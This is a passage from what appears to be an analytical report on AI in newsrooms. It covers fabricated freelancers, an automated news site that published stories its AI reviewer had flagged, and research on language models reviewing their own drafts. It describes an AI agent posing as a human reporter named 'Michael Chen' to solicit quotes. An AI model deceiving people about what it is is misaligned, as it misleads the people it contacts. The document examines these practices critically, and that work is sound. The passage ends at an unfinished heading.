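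Detectors wrongly passed the article about invented weddings twice, but two errors on one article don't give an error rate. A more basic problem is that detectors estimate whether AI wrote a text, while an editor needs to know whether its content is genuine. Tobitt's list includes a *Wall Street Journal* column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller that a detector rated 100 percent AI. Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI but denied that it wrote the whole column, and the newspaper stood by the column as his genuine opinion. An editor who relied on detectors would have rejected it.

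Other editors had turned Blanchard down after fairly simple checks. One asked for examples of earlier work and received two academic papers. He searched for the titles and found that other people had written them, with Blanchard's name covering theirs on the first page, Tobitt reports. Jacob Furedi, who runs the newsletter *Dispatch*, doubted her pitch about a former mining town in Colorado and alerted Press Gazette. Its investigation led several more outlets to remove her articles.

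Blanchard's copy was smooth, but badly written drafts can get through too. Caroline Williams, a British science journalist, has seen the draft that her impersonator sent to *Science* and called it "dry, clunky and badly written". The editors did their job and made it publishable over several rounds, but in fixing the prose they also removed any sign that might have made a later reader suspicious.

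A conventional fact-check might not have exposed this impostor either. *Science* says that the writer had deceived both the story's sources and its editors, always by email. Those sources could have told a checker that they had corresponded with Caroline Williams. *Science* has found no specific factual errors in the article, although two of its quotes had already appeared in other writers' stories. A phone call to the real Williams would have exposed the impostor, as long as the editor did not take the number from the impostor's email.

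Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at The Local, accepted a pitch from Goldiee and then wondered whether she lived in Toronto, so he contacted people she had quoted. A doctor she claimed to have interviewed told him they had never spoken, and people quoted in her earlier articles gave similar answers. Four publications, including *The Guardian*, removed her work. Hune-Brown called the *Guardian* article, an essay about music, "a good ChatGPT piece" and could see why anyone would be fooled.

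Each published article also makes the next one easier to place. Press Gazette's *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles* found that at least six outlets had published Blanchard, who used links to those articles to look legitimate. The same thing happened in Canada with "Daniel Robson", an apparently AI-generated commentator who appeared more than two dozen times. Policy Options (2026), a policy magazine, removed his article when it could not resolve doubts about his identity. Its editor, Les Perreaux, said he had accepted Robson partly because other Canadian outlets had already published him, which Perreaux called "a form of trust cascade", Tobitt reports. Nearly a month of cooperative editing had reassured him further.

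This is a human version of correlated errors. Bylines at six outlets would have been strong evidence that Blanchard was real if each outlet had vetted her independently, but the outlets relied on one another's bylines, so all six were hardly better evidence than the first.

Editors also trusted their suppliers. The operators behind "Bogus Bylines" worked from Iran, used ChatGPT to refine articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States, and placed them in about a dozen outlets. The publisher of the *Port St Joe Star* in Florida ran one without verifying the author because it came from a small think tank that regularly sent him columns. Another outlet, Daily Kos, carried its articles on a community platform that staff do not review before publication. The *Sun-Times* reading list came in a supplement from King Features, a syndication company owned by Hearst. Tobitt reports that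 a freelancer made the list with AI and that the newspaper's editorial staff did not review it. A few searches for the titles would have exposed the errors.

### Who noticed, and how

In nine of the eleven cases, the first warning came from outside the publisher. Shambaugh could recognize the error because he knew what he had written. The real Williams learned that someone was using her name and warned editors online, and *Science* saw her posts three months after publishing the article. OpenAI could examine the operators' ChatGPT accounts, which no newspaper could have done. Most of the others searched elsewhere for a quotation or a name, which the publisher could have done first.

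The other way newsrooms caught fake writers was through payment problems. *Wired* had caught Blanchard this way, and in April 2026 the *Mississippi Free Press* caught an invented columnist because the name on the invoice did not match the byline. The editor then found that the social media links in the writer's emails were dead or had never existed. A publisher has to ask who someone is in order to pay them, so the accounts department ended up making the identity check that the editors had skipped. That check works only on writers who want to be paid. The *Ottawa Citizen* published Robson three times without paying him, so it had no invoice that could have exposed him.

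Outside warnings help only if they reach someone who acts on them. On 15 April, the day after publication, a reader named Iris asked the *Times* reporter on the social network Bluesky about the Poilievre quote, which she could not find in his March speeches. The *Times* corrected the article on 1 May, and its spokesperson told Cyca that the reporter was not a regular Bluesky user. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* reports that the quote had also run in print, on page A7. Ars Technica withdrew its article much faster, on the day of publication according to 404 Media, or two days later according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

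Publishers that reviewed other work found very different numbers of problems. Business Insider started with two essays by Blanchard and eventually removed 38 essays over doubts about their authors or truthfulness. An outside consultant reviewed everything else the *Berlingske* journalist had published that year and found only small errors in four articles, none connected with AI. Ars Technica also reviewed recent work and found nothing more. A publisher that discovers one fabrication can't tell whether it is isolated or one of dozens without checking the rest.

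CNET's audit is the most useful of these because it covered every story made with the tool. Editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the AI drafts before publication, but CNET still had to correct 41 of the 77 stories, or 53 percent. That is close to the 48 percent in Maier and Meyer's newspaper survey. The two figures measure different things, since CNET's staff judged their own work and counted vague wording and incomplete company names as well as factual errors. CNET's stories were also short basic explainers, which should be easier to get right than news. Despite these differences, CNET may have been more unusual in auditing all its AI stories than in how many it had to correct.

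### What a list of incidents leaves out

Outsiders appear to catch most of the errors partly because, as with hoaxes, the ones editors catch before publication usually go unrecorded. Some do become known. *The Grind*, a Toronto magazine, delayed its food issue in June 2025 after its editors identified seven commissioned articles that they strongly suspected were AI-written. The *Mississippi Free Press* withdrew three columns it had planned to run. In City AM's *Mass hallucinations*, a desk head at a British tabloid describes "a blizzard" of AI pitches, but nobody has counted how many such pitches editors stop.

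The lists also can't show how common errors are in AI-assisted articles. Apart from CNET's 77 stories and Vandermeersch's 53 posts, no one in these cases reports how many articles were made the same way without a fault. Thirty known incidents would be alarming among a thousand AI-assisted articles and much less so among a million. A rise in incidents from one year to the next also doesn't show that the tools or the editors are getting worse, because newsrooms are using AI more often, and more people are looking for its mistakes.

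Discovery also depends on whether the person misquoted sees the article. Shambaugh was in the middle of a widely covered story and was reading what people wrote about him. A council official misquoted on a small local site might never see the article. Cyca raises the case of a misrepresented source who does not want to challenge one of the world's biggest newspapers, and Maier's surveys suggest that such silence is normal. The known cases therefore probably over-represent famous outlets and people who are willing to complain.

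Sources also differ on what counts as an incident. Tobitt's list includes both false statements and broken rules. The *Financial Times*, for example, added a note to a column because a Harvard professor had used AI to shorten his draft, which the newspaper's code forbids. DW's *Germany's media rocked by AI scandal* (2026) describes two German outlets that deleted articles over undisclosed AI use. Neither case shows that readers were told anything untrue. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news reports about AI into incidents, hazards and background. The OECD's *Major Publications Retract AI-Generated Articles by Fake Journalist* (2025) classifies a report on the Blanchard affair as background because the report describes no direct or indirect harm. Someone counting incidents in the monitor could therefore miss a report that is central to Tobitt's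 list.

The main limitation of these cases as evidence about automated pipelines is that most involve a person misusing a tool or deceiving an editor. A pipeline can still have some of the same faults. It can lose an input, as the *Berlingske* journalist did, and a model may then invent the missing content. But the publisher can program the pipeline to stop when a document is missing and to compare every quotation with its source, a check that a reporter who is ill or in a hurry might skip. Several of these newsrooms already had a rule that should have prevented the error, but no way to make sure that anyone followed it.

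Invented freelancers are less of a threat to a publisher that commissions nobody, but their fabrications can still reach it through other outlets' work. Mashable and Fast Company followed up *Wired*'s story about weddings in online games, and Mashable called it a "charming feature". A pipeline that rewrote the story while it was online would have repeated the fabrication, even with a perfect source check.

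## What has happened where software reviews and publishes the copy?

Automated news sites rarely let outsiders see what their checks flagged. The Wire by Acutus, an anonymous American site that launched on 29 December 2025, revealed this by accident. The data its website sent to visitors' browsers included the internal review record of every article, 94 of them by April 2026. Johnston, in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, used these records and the site's code to work out how The Wire made its stories. He runs The Midas Project, a non-profit that investigates AI companies.

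### Forty-two warnings

According to Johnston's reconstruction, someone started each story by filling in a form with background for the AI and suggested questions for an "AI interviewer". A button labelled "Generate Story Draft" then produced the article. An AI reviewer checked the draft in several passes. It scored quote accuracy, source verification, Associated Press style and a category labelled only "acutus" out of 100, and gave the fact-check only a status. It listed problems and proposed corrections in every category except "acutus". The site logged when each problem was resolved.

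The reviewer gave 42 of the 94 stories (45 percent) an overall status of "needs_revision", and Acutus published all 42. The median time between the first resolved issue in a story and the last was 44 seconds, and the median time from the last resolved issue to the publication click was ten seconds.

These records don't quite prove that nobody took the warnings seriously. The 44 seconds exclude any time the operator spent reading before dealing with the first issue. The software may also have set the status when it first reviewed the draft and not updated it after the corrections, so some of the 42 stories may have had their problems fixed. But a person can read only about 40 words in ten seconds, so the operator can't have reread a typical story after the last change.

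Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* calls the pipeline fully automated. Johnston presumes that a person resolved the issues and pressed the button, in which case that person could have approved or stopped every story. A rule that blocked every story marked "needs_revision" would have held back nearly half the site's output without anyone's attention.

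Nobody has tested whether the reviewer's warnings were correct. If breaches of Associated Press style could trigger the status, some of the 42 stories may have contained nothing worse than a wrong abbreviation, and an operator who saw several such warnings would soon learn to click past them. The records are good evidence of a failure to act on warnings, but they don't show how many faults the reviewer missed in the other 52 stories, so they can't be used to calculate the share of faults it caught.

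### What the Acutus review did not cover

Some of the site's worst problems mostly fell outside the categories its reviewer scored. One article quoted Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, praising the New Hampshire governor's housing policy. Johnston found so much overlap between the site's stories and the firm's client list that he concluded Novus appeared to run the site. If he is right, even an accurate quote could mislead readers, who were not told that Hynes's firm was also the publisher. A standards editor who knew who owned the site would have caught this.

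Other articles quoted unnamed Republican strategists and Senate staff whose views suited whichever interest the story favoured. Johnston suspects that someone fed these quotes into the system with the background material. If so, a program that compares the draft with the supplied notes would pass them all. *Der Spiegel*'s checkers had the same trouble with Relotius, because their evidence came from the person they were checking.

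Acutus could collect fresh evidence from people by emailing them as a reporter named "Michael Chen", who appears to have been an AI agent. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* says the campaign group received one of these emails in February, asking for a response to an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, got another in April that already included the story's full title, and he could answer only in writing.

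The agent Winnie sent 113 emails and got no interviews, but Acutus had more success. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with what he took to be a group of independent journalists, though he had probably been answering software. This suggests that an agent can get people to talk if it hides what it is, but a reputable publisher could hardly adopt that method. When a request for comment arrives with a finished headline, the reply can add a quote to the story but seems unlikely to change its claims.

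Calvin thought the email looked odd and forwarded it to Johnston, so someone outside the site again discovered the problem. By August the site had published nothing since the investigation, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). Johnston also traced links from Novus to a political fund backed by OpenAI's president. Landymore, writing for Futurism, calls the connection to OpenAI circumstantial, and both the company and the fund have distanced themselves from the site.

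### Who reads RuntimeWire before it appears?

RuntimeWire is a more serious attempt at journalism. Ryan Merket, a technology entrepreneur in Austin, launched it in May 2026 to cover startups and AI, and he puts his name on every story. In *How I Built RuntimeWire*, Merket (2026) describes the software as three agents that serve as an assignment editor, a reporter and a copy desk.

Every 30 seconds, a program looks for sources that are due to be checked again, such as news feeds, web pages and lists of accounts on X. When it finds a promising post on X, it collects the author's whole thread, up to about 50 posts, because a single post rarely contains the whole story. The assignment editor, which runs on a small, fast model, reviews up to 25 candidates at a time and drops anything older than about 48 hours. It also tries to separate real news from repeated press releases. Other agents then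 write and edit the stories it approves.

According to Kate Knibbs's August 2026 profile of the site in *Wired*, Merket usually reads a story before it appears. But if the agents decide that a story poses few legal risks, the AI editor publishes it and Merket reads it afterward.

Merket's other descriptions of the process leave this out. Ingram's *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI* quotes an email he sent to journalists about 11 weeks after the launch, which described "a human editor making the final call". Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?* quotes the site's ethics page as saying that "the pipeline starts and ends with people". Merket was more precise with Kahn, telling her that his editorial responsibility includes deciding what the system can publish automatically. A reader who relied on the ethics page would reasonably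 assume that a person had read every story before it was published.

None of these accounts gives the share of stories published without a person reading them first, and the volume alone isn't enough to work it out. RuntimeWire published 1,627 articles in its first 11 weeks, or about 21 a day. At ten minutes each, Merket could read a day's articles in three and a half hours. But he told *Wired* that he once published more than 80 articles in a week while camping in a national park, running the site by text message from his phone.

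Sorting stories by legal risk is a sensible way to use one editor's limited time, but it has two weaknesses. First, a story can be legally safe and still be wrong. If RuntimeWire reports that a startup raised $50 million when it raised $15 million, nobody is likely to sue, but readers who invest in startups will be badly misinformed. Second, the agents decide which stories a person checks before publication, so they can let their own mistakes through. If they miss that a sentence accuses someone of fraud, they may rate the story as low risk and publish it before the editor reads it.

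### A scoop in six minutes

The site's best-known story shows how well this can work. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used a message board while attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Merket, who was not there, saw a photo online with a link to the live captions, decided the disclosure was news and gave the transcript to his agents. The first version appeared about six minutes later, more than three hours before *Wired*'s report.

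Ingram, who has covered technology for many years, says the article is 1,500 words long and thought it was better than much of what human reporters write. *Wired* was less impressed. It found a typo in the line below the headline and thought it strange that the story focused on the agents rebuilding the message board, when the bigger news was that they had created one at all. A good line editor would probably have fixed both problems, but neither involved a false statement.

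At an ordinary reading speed, 1,500 words take about six minutes. Unless the first version was much shorter, Merket can't have read it carefully before publication, let alone compared it with the transcript. Merket also says he contacts the companies and people he writes about for comment before publishing, and six minutes leaves little time for anyone to reply. The short time for replies mattered less in this case because OpenAI was describing its own conduct in public.

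The story also suited the software unusually well. Its central claims came from a transcript of the company's own talk, so a source check could cover most of them and outside checks were almost unnecessary. A story built on a leaked document or an anonymous tip would need those outside checks. This success is also one article out of nearly 2,000, and like the newsroom failures, it is known because of its outcome.

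RuntimeWire also ran its own 50-task benchmark, on which the best model scored 0.79. Another model did the grading, so the score depends partly on that model's judgement, and any mistakes that both models overlook would raise it. With only 50 tasks, a gap of a few points between two models could easily be chance. More importantly, a high score on test tasks doesn't establish that published stories are accurate, since those stories include whatever unusual material the sources supplied that day.

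### What rejection rates measure

Several of these publishers can point to the amount of material their software turns down.

| Publisher | What the software turned down | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Acutus | 42 of 94 stories marked "needs_revision" | Published |
| RuntimeWire | About 98% of 71,796 stories | Not published |
| Moj Kraj, in Croatia | 70 to 80 of about 100 drafts a day | Below the score needed for publication |
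| *VG*, in Norway | About one in six attempts at headlines and search terms | Rejected before people check the rest |

RuntimeWire's figure may overstate how strictly the site edits. Ingram reports it as the share of "stories written" that the site did not publish. But by Merket's account, the agents write up a story only after the assignment editor has approved it, so many of the 71,796 may have been candidates that never became drafts. The assignment editor also removes duplicates, old news and trivia, and a site could reject 98 percent of its material for these reasons without catching any factual errors.

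Moj Kraj's score has a similar problem. According to Abu-Fadel, developer Tihomir Jauk rates drafts on several factors, including neutrality. A balanced draft might score quite well on neutrality even if the council meeting it describes never took place.

*VG*'s check is narrower, so its rejection rate is easier to interpret, but it still doesn't measure the share of faulty headlines caught. Suppose the software produces 600 headlines, of which 60 are faulty, and the second model rejects 100, or one in six. The rejection rate would be the same whether the model caught all 60 faulty headlines and wrongly rejected 40 good ones, or caught only ten and wrongly rejected 90, leaving 50 faulty headlines for the staff to find.

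*VG* could find out which is closer to the truth, because people check what the second model lets through. If they recorded every fault they found, the newspaper would know at least some of what the model had missed. Someone would also have to check a sample of the rejected headlines to estimate how many were false alarms.

The same is true of Mediahuis, whose trial uses separate agents for writing, legal review and fact-checking, with a person at the end. The agents miss at least as many faults as that person finds, and the person will miss some too. Nicholas De Leon, the founder of *Tucson Daily Brief*, told the Reuters Institute that his AI drafts about town hall meetings are about 90 percent ready to publish. That could mean that nine drafts in ten need no changes or that every draft needs a little work, and a log of his edits would show which.

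A fully automated site has no such record unless someone checks its stories after publication, although it can count what its software rejected.

### Seven corrections

By August 2026, RuntimeWire had published nearly 2,000 stories and issued three corrections, or about one for every 650 stories. The Associated Press issued one for every 400 in early 2018. If 5 percent of RuntimeWire's stories contained an error, roughly a tenth of the share in Maier and Meyer's newspaper survey, about 100 would be flawed. Three corrections would be consistent with that many errors, because newspapers correct few of their own mistakes.

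Merket has also removed stories that were correct. His agents found some scoops about startups by searching company websites, and he retracted them as a favour when the companies asked. "Founder to founder, it's like, I get it," he told *Wired*. A newspaper's standards editor would normally have refused. Because of these retractions, a count of retracted stories is an even worse measure of accuracy than a count of corrections.

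Redazione Zero, the Italian site where no person reads stories before they are published, has published four corrections. Abu-Fadel reports that one involved a misinterpreted fact-check, but doesn't say whether the fact-check came from someone else or from the system's own verifiers. The second would be more worrying, because the pipeline would have misinterpreted the result of a check that had worked.

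The site has a clearer complaints process than many human newsrooms. Readers can challenge an article and get an answer within 48 hours, and the publisher, Emilio Salmeri, not the software, decides on corrections and withdrawals. He steps in only after someone has noticed a problem, which takes far less of his time than reading everything, but the process does not catch errors that no reader reports.

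Salmeri has tried to limit the damage such errors can do. Besides banning crime and court stories, his charter forbids the site from giving medical advice or doses and from identifying minors. A verifier may still miss a wrong figure in a health story, but the figure shouldn't be a dose that a reader might take.

A commenter under Johnston's article says that Acutus published falsehoods about PauseAI and left them uncorrected after the commenter pointed them out. This is one person's account, and the commenter was plainly angry, but it is consistent with the review records, which show that the operator had little interest in warnings.

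### Missed, ignored or never checked

An outsider who finds a false statement on an automated site usually can't tell what went wrong in the pipeline. The site Surrey Speak, for example, has published an AI-generated picture of a murder victim and false claims about a politician. A check could have missed these faults or flagged them without stopping publication, or there may have been no check that covered them. A missing check is quite likely for the picture if the software reviewed only text.

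The publisher needs to know whether the software missed the fault, flagged it without stopping publication, or was never set up to check for it, because each case needs a different remedy. A better model might catch more false claims, but it would have made no difference at Acutus if the operator was going to publish stories regardless of the reviewer's flags. Blocking flagged stories would have helped there, though it would also have delayed some sound ones. Neither change would help with a fault the software wasn't set up to check for, such as an undisclosed link between a source and the publisher.

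The Dissent, an AI-written site about San Francisco that Dakota Carrasco runs in his spare time, already publishes part of what an outsider would need to examine it. According to the site, every story shows which agent wrote it, which agent reviewed it and what material it was built from. If the site also showed what the reviewer had flagged and what happened next, anyone could examine it as Johnston examined Acutus, without having to search the code. But its stories tend to name their sources without linking to them, which Carrasco told *Wired* he was working on.

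None of these sites appears to have published an audited error rate. Abu-Fadel points out that the Reuters Institute's feature on AI-run newsrooms, the fullest account of several of them, did not independently audit their accuracy either. CNET's review of its 77 AI-drafted stories is the closest thing to such an audit, but those stories had human editors.

### When the sources are automated too

Automated sites depend on material from elsewhere, and more of it now comes from other automated sites. Citybiz, a business site that mostly publishes press releases for a fee, ran its own AI-written version of RuntimeWire's Black Hat story, according to Ingram. If the original had contained a mistake, Citybiz could have repeated it, and any pipeline that then drew on both would have had two articles that seemed to confirm each other.

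Acutus offered its articles free to other publishers as a wire service and gave AI programs permission to read them. A file written for those programs described the site as independent journalism with "a strict zero-hallucination editorial standard". A model that relied on this description would have treated anonymous advocacy as a reliable source.

Nicholas Diakopoulos, who runs the Computational Journalism Lab at Northwestern University, and a colleague asked AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude about four topics. The tools returned AI-written sources 16 percent of the time, *Wired* reports. Four topics are too few to give a general rate, and an AI-written source can be accurate. The supply of AI-written material is growing, though. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, was tracking more than 3,700 AI spam news domains by August 2026, up from 277 in June 2023, according to Plagiarism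 Today. Some of that increase may come from better detection.

Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, has a related problem on a much larger scale. Its articles carried a note that xAI's own model, Grok, had fact-checked them. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared its citations with Wikipedia's in *What did Elon change?* and found that Grokipedia cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted, including dozens of links to sites such as the white supremacist forum Stormfront. A claim that cites a bad source can still be true, but checking that it matches a page on Stormfront gives no reason to believe it.

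Redazione Zero's two news-gathering agents run on models from different companies, which should help when one of them misses a story or misreads an article. Using different models helps much less if both agents find the same false report, or two rewritten versions of it on sites that look unrelated.

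## Can a model find the errors in its own draft?

Researchers have tested how well language models catch errors, while similar tests of working editors are hard to find. They ask a model questions with known answers, or plant errors in a text, and count the errors it notices when it reviews the work.

In self-review, the model usually writes a draft, criticises it in response to a second prompt, and uses the criticism to revise it in response to a third. This is cheap because the publisher only has to run the same model again.

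One objection to self-review is that the model has the same information when it reviews as when it writes. If it has wrongly learned that the law requires a brake inspection every 12 weeks, it will put that in the Harrow Coaches story and approve it in the review. Seeing the draft may also make the model more likely to defend what it has already written.

Checking can be easier than writing. Someone who can't remember a minister's name may still know that a suggested name is wrong. A publisher can also have the model review the draft in a new session, without the conversation that produced it, or give the model a search tool so it can find information it lacked when writing.

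### Finding, fixing and leaving alone

Many studies compare accuracy before and after a review, but this comparison combines three abilities: finding errors, correcting them, and leaving correct text alone. A reviewer could do any one of these and fail at the others. In the Harrow draft, a reviewer should notice that 11 of 46 is not "almost a third", change the phrase to "about a quarter", and keep the correct count of 11.

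*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured finding and fixing errors separately on school maths problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82 percent of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 27 percent of them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10 percent but corrected 29 percent, probably because it sometimes solved the problem correctly on a second attempt without noticing its first mistake. Both models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that the number of corrections is a poor measure of how many errors a model can find.

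The best-known early experiment found that self-review made answers worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their response and answer again, with no outside help. On 200 school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent after one round and to 89 percent after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 76 to 38 percent, apparently because the wrong options looked plausible and the request for a review led the model to pick one.

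Earlier studies had reported large gains, but some used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 90 percent on the common-sense questions. This procedure keeps the model from changing any correct answer, but it requires knowing which answers are correct, and a publisher needs a reviewer to find that out.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) and found no convincing case of a model improving its answers to general tasks through prompting alone. They concluded that models could usually fix an error once they had reliable feedback, but had difficulty producing that feedback themselves. Self-review did work when the model had good outside information or extensive training in correction, or when the task was unusually easy to check, such as listing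 politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately.

### The blind spot for a model's own errors

A model that misses an error may not know the right answer, or may know it but not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. If the model corrected the error only in the user's message, it had the knowledge needed to correct its own reply.

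Some of the questions were trivial, such as which letter comes after A. On the easiest set, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7 percent of the time when the error was the user's and 42.7 percent of the time when the error appeared to be its own. Tsui calls the relative drop between these two rates the "blind spot", which here is 57 percent. The average for 14 open models was 64.5 percent.

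Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 percent. Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Ordinary training examples contain almost no cases of a writer stopping to correct a mistake, while the examples used for reasoning models contain many.

However, the 64.5 percent figure comes from errors that Tsui planted, mostly in maths and logic. When models saw their own real mistakes presented as someone else's, they reached the right answer only 4 to 11 percent of the time. The models were small, and the test counted only correct final answers, so they may have detected more errors than they could fix. Still, the result suggests that models fail to correct many of their own errors mainly because they lack the necessary knowledge, which relabelling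 the draft can't supply.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to self-review by asking models to check their reasoning. The researchers then repeated a wrong claim word for word as though it came from a user, a tool or a stored memory. In ten of 12 settings, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model named the claim and rejected it. With the memory label, Llama 3.3 70B's rate on maths rose from 0 to 87 percent. Final answers did not improve, because the models had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. In a news pipeline, a reviewer model that calculates 24 percent but doesn't flag "almost a third" would leave the error in the story.

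Each setting had only 30 test items, and repeating the wrong claim also singled it out for the model. A pipeline has no way to pick out the wrong claim beforehand, but it could split a draft into single claims and present each one separately. That would single out the correct claims too, which could lead the model to flag more correct claims as wrong.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge models' own wrong answers to questions about medical images, rather than planted errors. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the judge had produced it, even after allowing for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. A different checker may therefore help, especially a stronger one. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), small models lost 2 to 3 points of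 accuracy when they chose among their own maths answers, while a stronger checker raised accuracy by 3.5 to 6 points.

### Does a fresh session help?

If the earlier conversation steers the reviewer, starting a new one should help. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 items (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors.

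| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Same session, once | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same session, second time | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Fresh session, text only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Fresh session, with the original instructions | 21.8% | 27.4% |

The fresh session found about as many errors as a single review in the original session, and its small lead on a score combining both columns could easily be chance. It was clearly better only than a second review in the same session. The first version of the paper claimed a broader advantage, but most of it disappeared when Song later excluded one run whose records could not be verified.

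Both kinds of review caught about half of the purely factual errors and far fewer of the omissions and passages that readers could misunderstand. These rates may be slightly too low because a program matched findings to planted errors partly by their wording, so it could have missed correct findings that were worded differently. Some unmatched findings may also have been real faults that nobody planted. Even so, a publisher that relied on a fresh session alone would probably miss many errors.

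### Checking facts from memory

News depends heavily on names, dates and events, so trivia questions are a closer test than maths problems. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B about 7,200 trivia questions, then showed the model each of its answers and asked whether it was correct.

Gemma caught 32 percent of its wrong answers and mistakenly flagged 2 percent of its correct ones. Letting it answer again raised its accuracy from 75.5 to 79.2 percent, so self-review helped somewhat here. But when it changed an answer, the new one was right only about 28 to 40 percent of the time.

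Even a false alarm rate of 2 percent adds up, because an article contains many facts. Suppose an article has 50 checkable claims, one of them false. At Gemma's rates, the review would miss the false claim two times in three and wrongly flag one of the others on average. If false alarms were independent, about 64 percent of completely accurate 50-claim articles would get at least one, so a publisher that blocked every flagged article would lose most of its accurate ones.

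The rates for real articles could well be worse. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that models judged their own facts moderately well in short trivia answers but poorly in long texts, scoring 0.58 to 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Many trivia answers are also widely available on the web, but a model can't have learned what a council decided last night. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), GPT-3.5 caught 58 percent of its own invented facts, and the paper concluded that such checks work only if the model has enough knowledge of the subject.

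### Agents that can test their own work

Newer models do better when they can collect evidence. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, working through a computer's command line. They identified when each agent first had a complete solution, recreated that solution and ran the official test on it, so they could compare the result with the agent's own verdict.

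The agents checked their work 99.5 percent of the time without being told to. In their first round of checks, they caught 61 percent of the wrong solutions and wrongly flagged at most about 10 percent of the correct ones. They then repaired about half of the errors they had caught. When they found nothing wrong in the first round, the solution was correct only 52 percent of the time, partly because most first attempts were wrong.

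Stronger models didn't necessarily find a larger share of their errors. GPT-5.5 caught 50 percent of its errors in the first round, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B caught 70 percent. But GPT-5.5 got far more tasks right at the first attempt, so its remaining errors were probably harder to spot. GPT-5.5 also repaired 75 percent of the errors it caught, compared with 24 percent for Qwen.

The agents' overall success rate rose from 32 percent for first solutions to 57 percent for final ones. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 49 to 79 percent. Its first round of checks can't explain all of that gain, so later rounds must have helped too. In Song's experiment, by contrast, a second look added no new evidence and did not help.

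### From maths and code to news

A maths problem contains everything the reviewer needs to find the answer. The same is true of some editorial checks, such as whether the percentages add up or the headline contradicts the story. Results from maths should carry over reasonably well to these checks, and reasoning models should be fairly good at them.

They carry over much less well to claims about the world. A model that doubts its answer to a maths problem can solve it again, but it can't work out by reasoning alone whether a mechanic exists. With code, the agent can run the program and read the error message. The nearest equivalent for a news story is to open the source document or phone the person quoted. Luo's figures therefore support giving a reviewer tools, but they don't show that a model can check an article by rereading it.

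*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes work closer to editorial prose, such as law and humanities essays. The researchers gave 34 models 1,000 problems and graded each answer against a checklist of about ten points. The models barely improved their answers over five rounds of revision without guidance. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and finished at 31.3, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1.

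The models did much better when the researchers told them which items on the grading checklist they had missed. Claude Opus 4.1 gained almost 80 points and reached 98.4. Feedback taken directly from the checklist makes this an unusually generous test, but the result supports Kamoi's view that finding the errors is the hard part. A model may be able to fix its own draft if an outside check identifies exactly what is wrong.

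### When review damages a correct draft

A reviewer that rewrites text can also introduce errors. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open models that revised their answers without new evidence. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 tests on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on cause and effect.

Zhang calls the share of correct answers that a revision spoils the harm rate, and the share of wrong answers that it repairs the recovery rate. The change in accuracy is then:

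change = (share wrong at first × recovery rate) − (share correct at first × harm rate)

Llama 3.1 70B, for example, repaired 35 percent of its wrong answers on reading comprehension and spoiled only 5.4 percent of its correct ones. But 89 percent of its answers had been correct before the review, so it spoiled 159 answers and repaired 122, and its accuracy fell. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only if fewer than about 87 percent of the original answers are correct.

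This is a serious problem for news, where most claims in a competent draft should be right. If 98 percent of the claims are correct and the reviewer fixes 35 percent of the wrong ones, it must introduce errors into fewer than about 0.7 percent of the correct ones to reduce the total number of errors. This calculation counts all errors equally, but introducing an error into a correct accusation could do far more harm than fixing a misspelled street name would prevent.

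The wording of the request matters too. Zhang tested five instructions on reading comprehension questions, and all of them lowered average accuracy. The neutral instruction lowered it least, while pressing the models harder to change their answers made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science test, self-review worsened 342 answers and improved 233. In 70 percent of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the model had flagged a nonexistent error.

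Publishers can avoid some of this damage by letting the reviewer flag claims but not rewrite them. A false alarm then delays a story or takes up an editor's time, but it doesn't add a new error.

### An invented date

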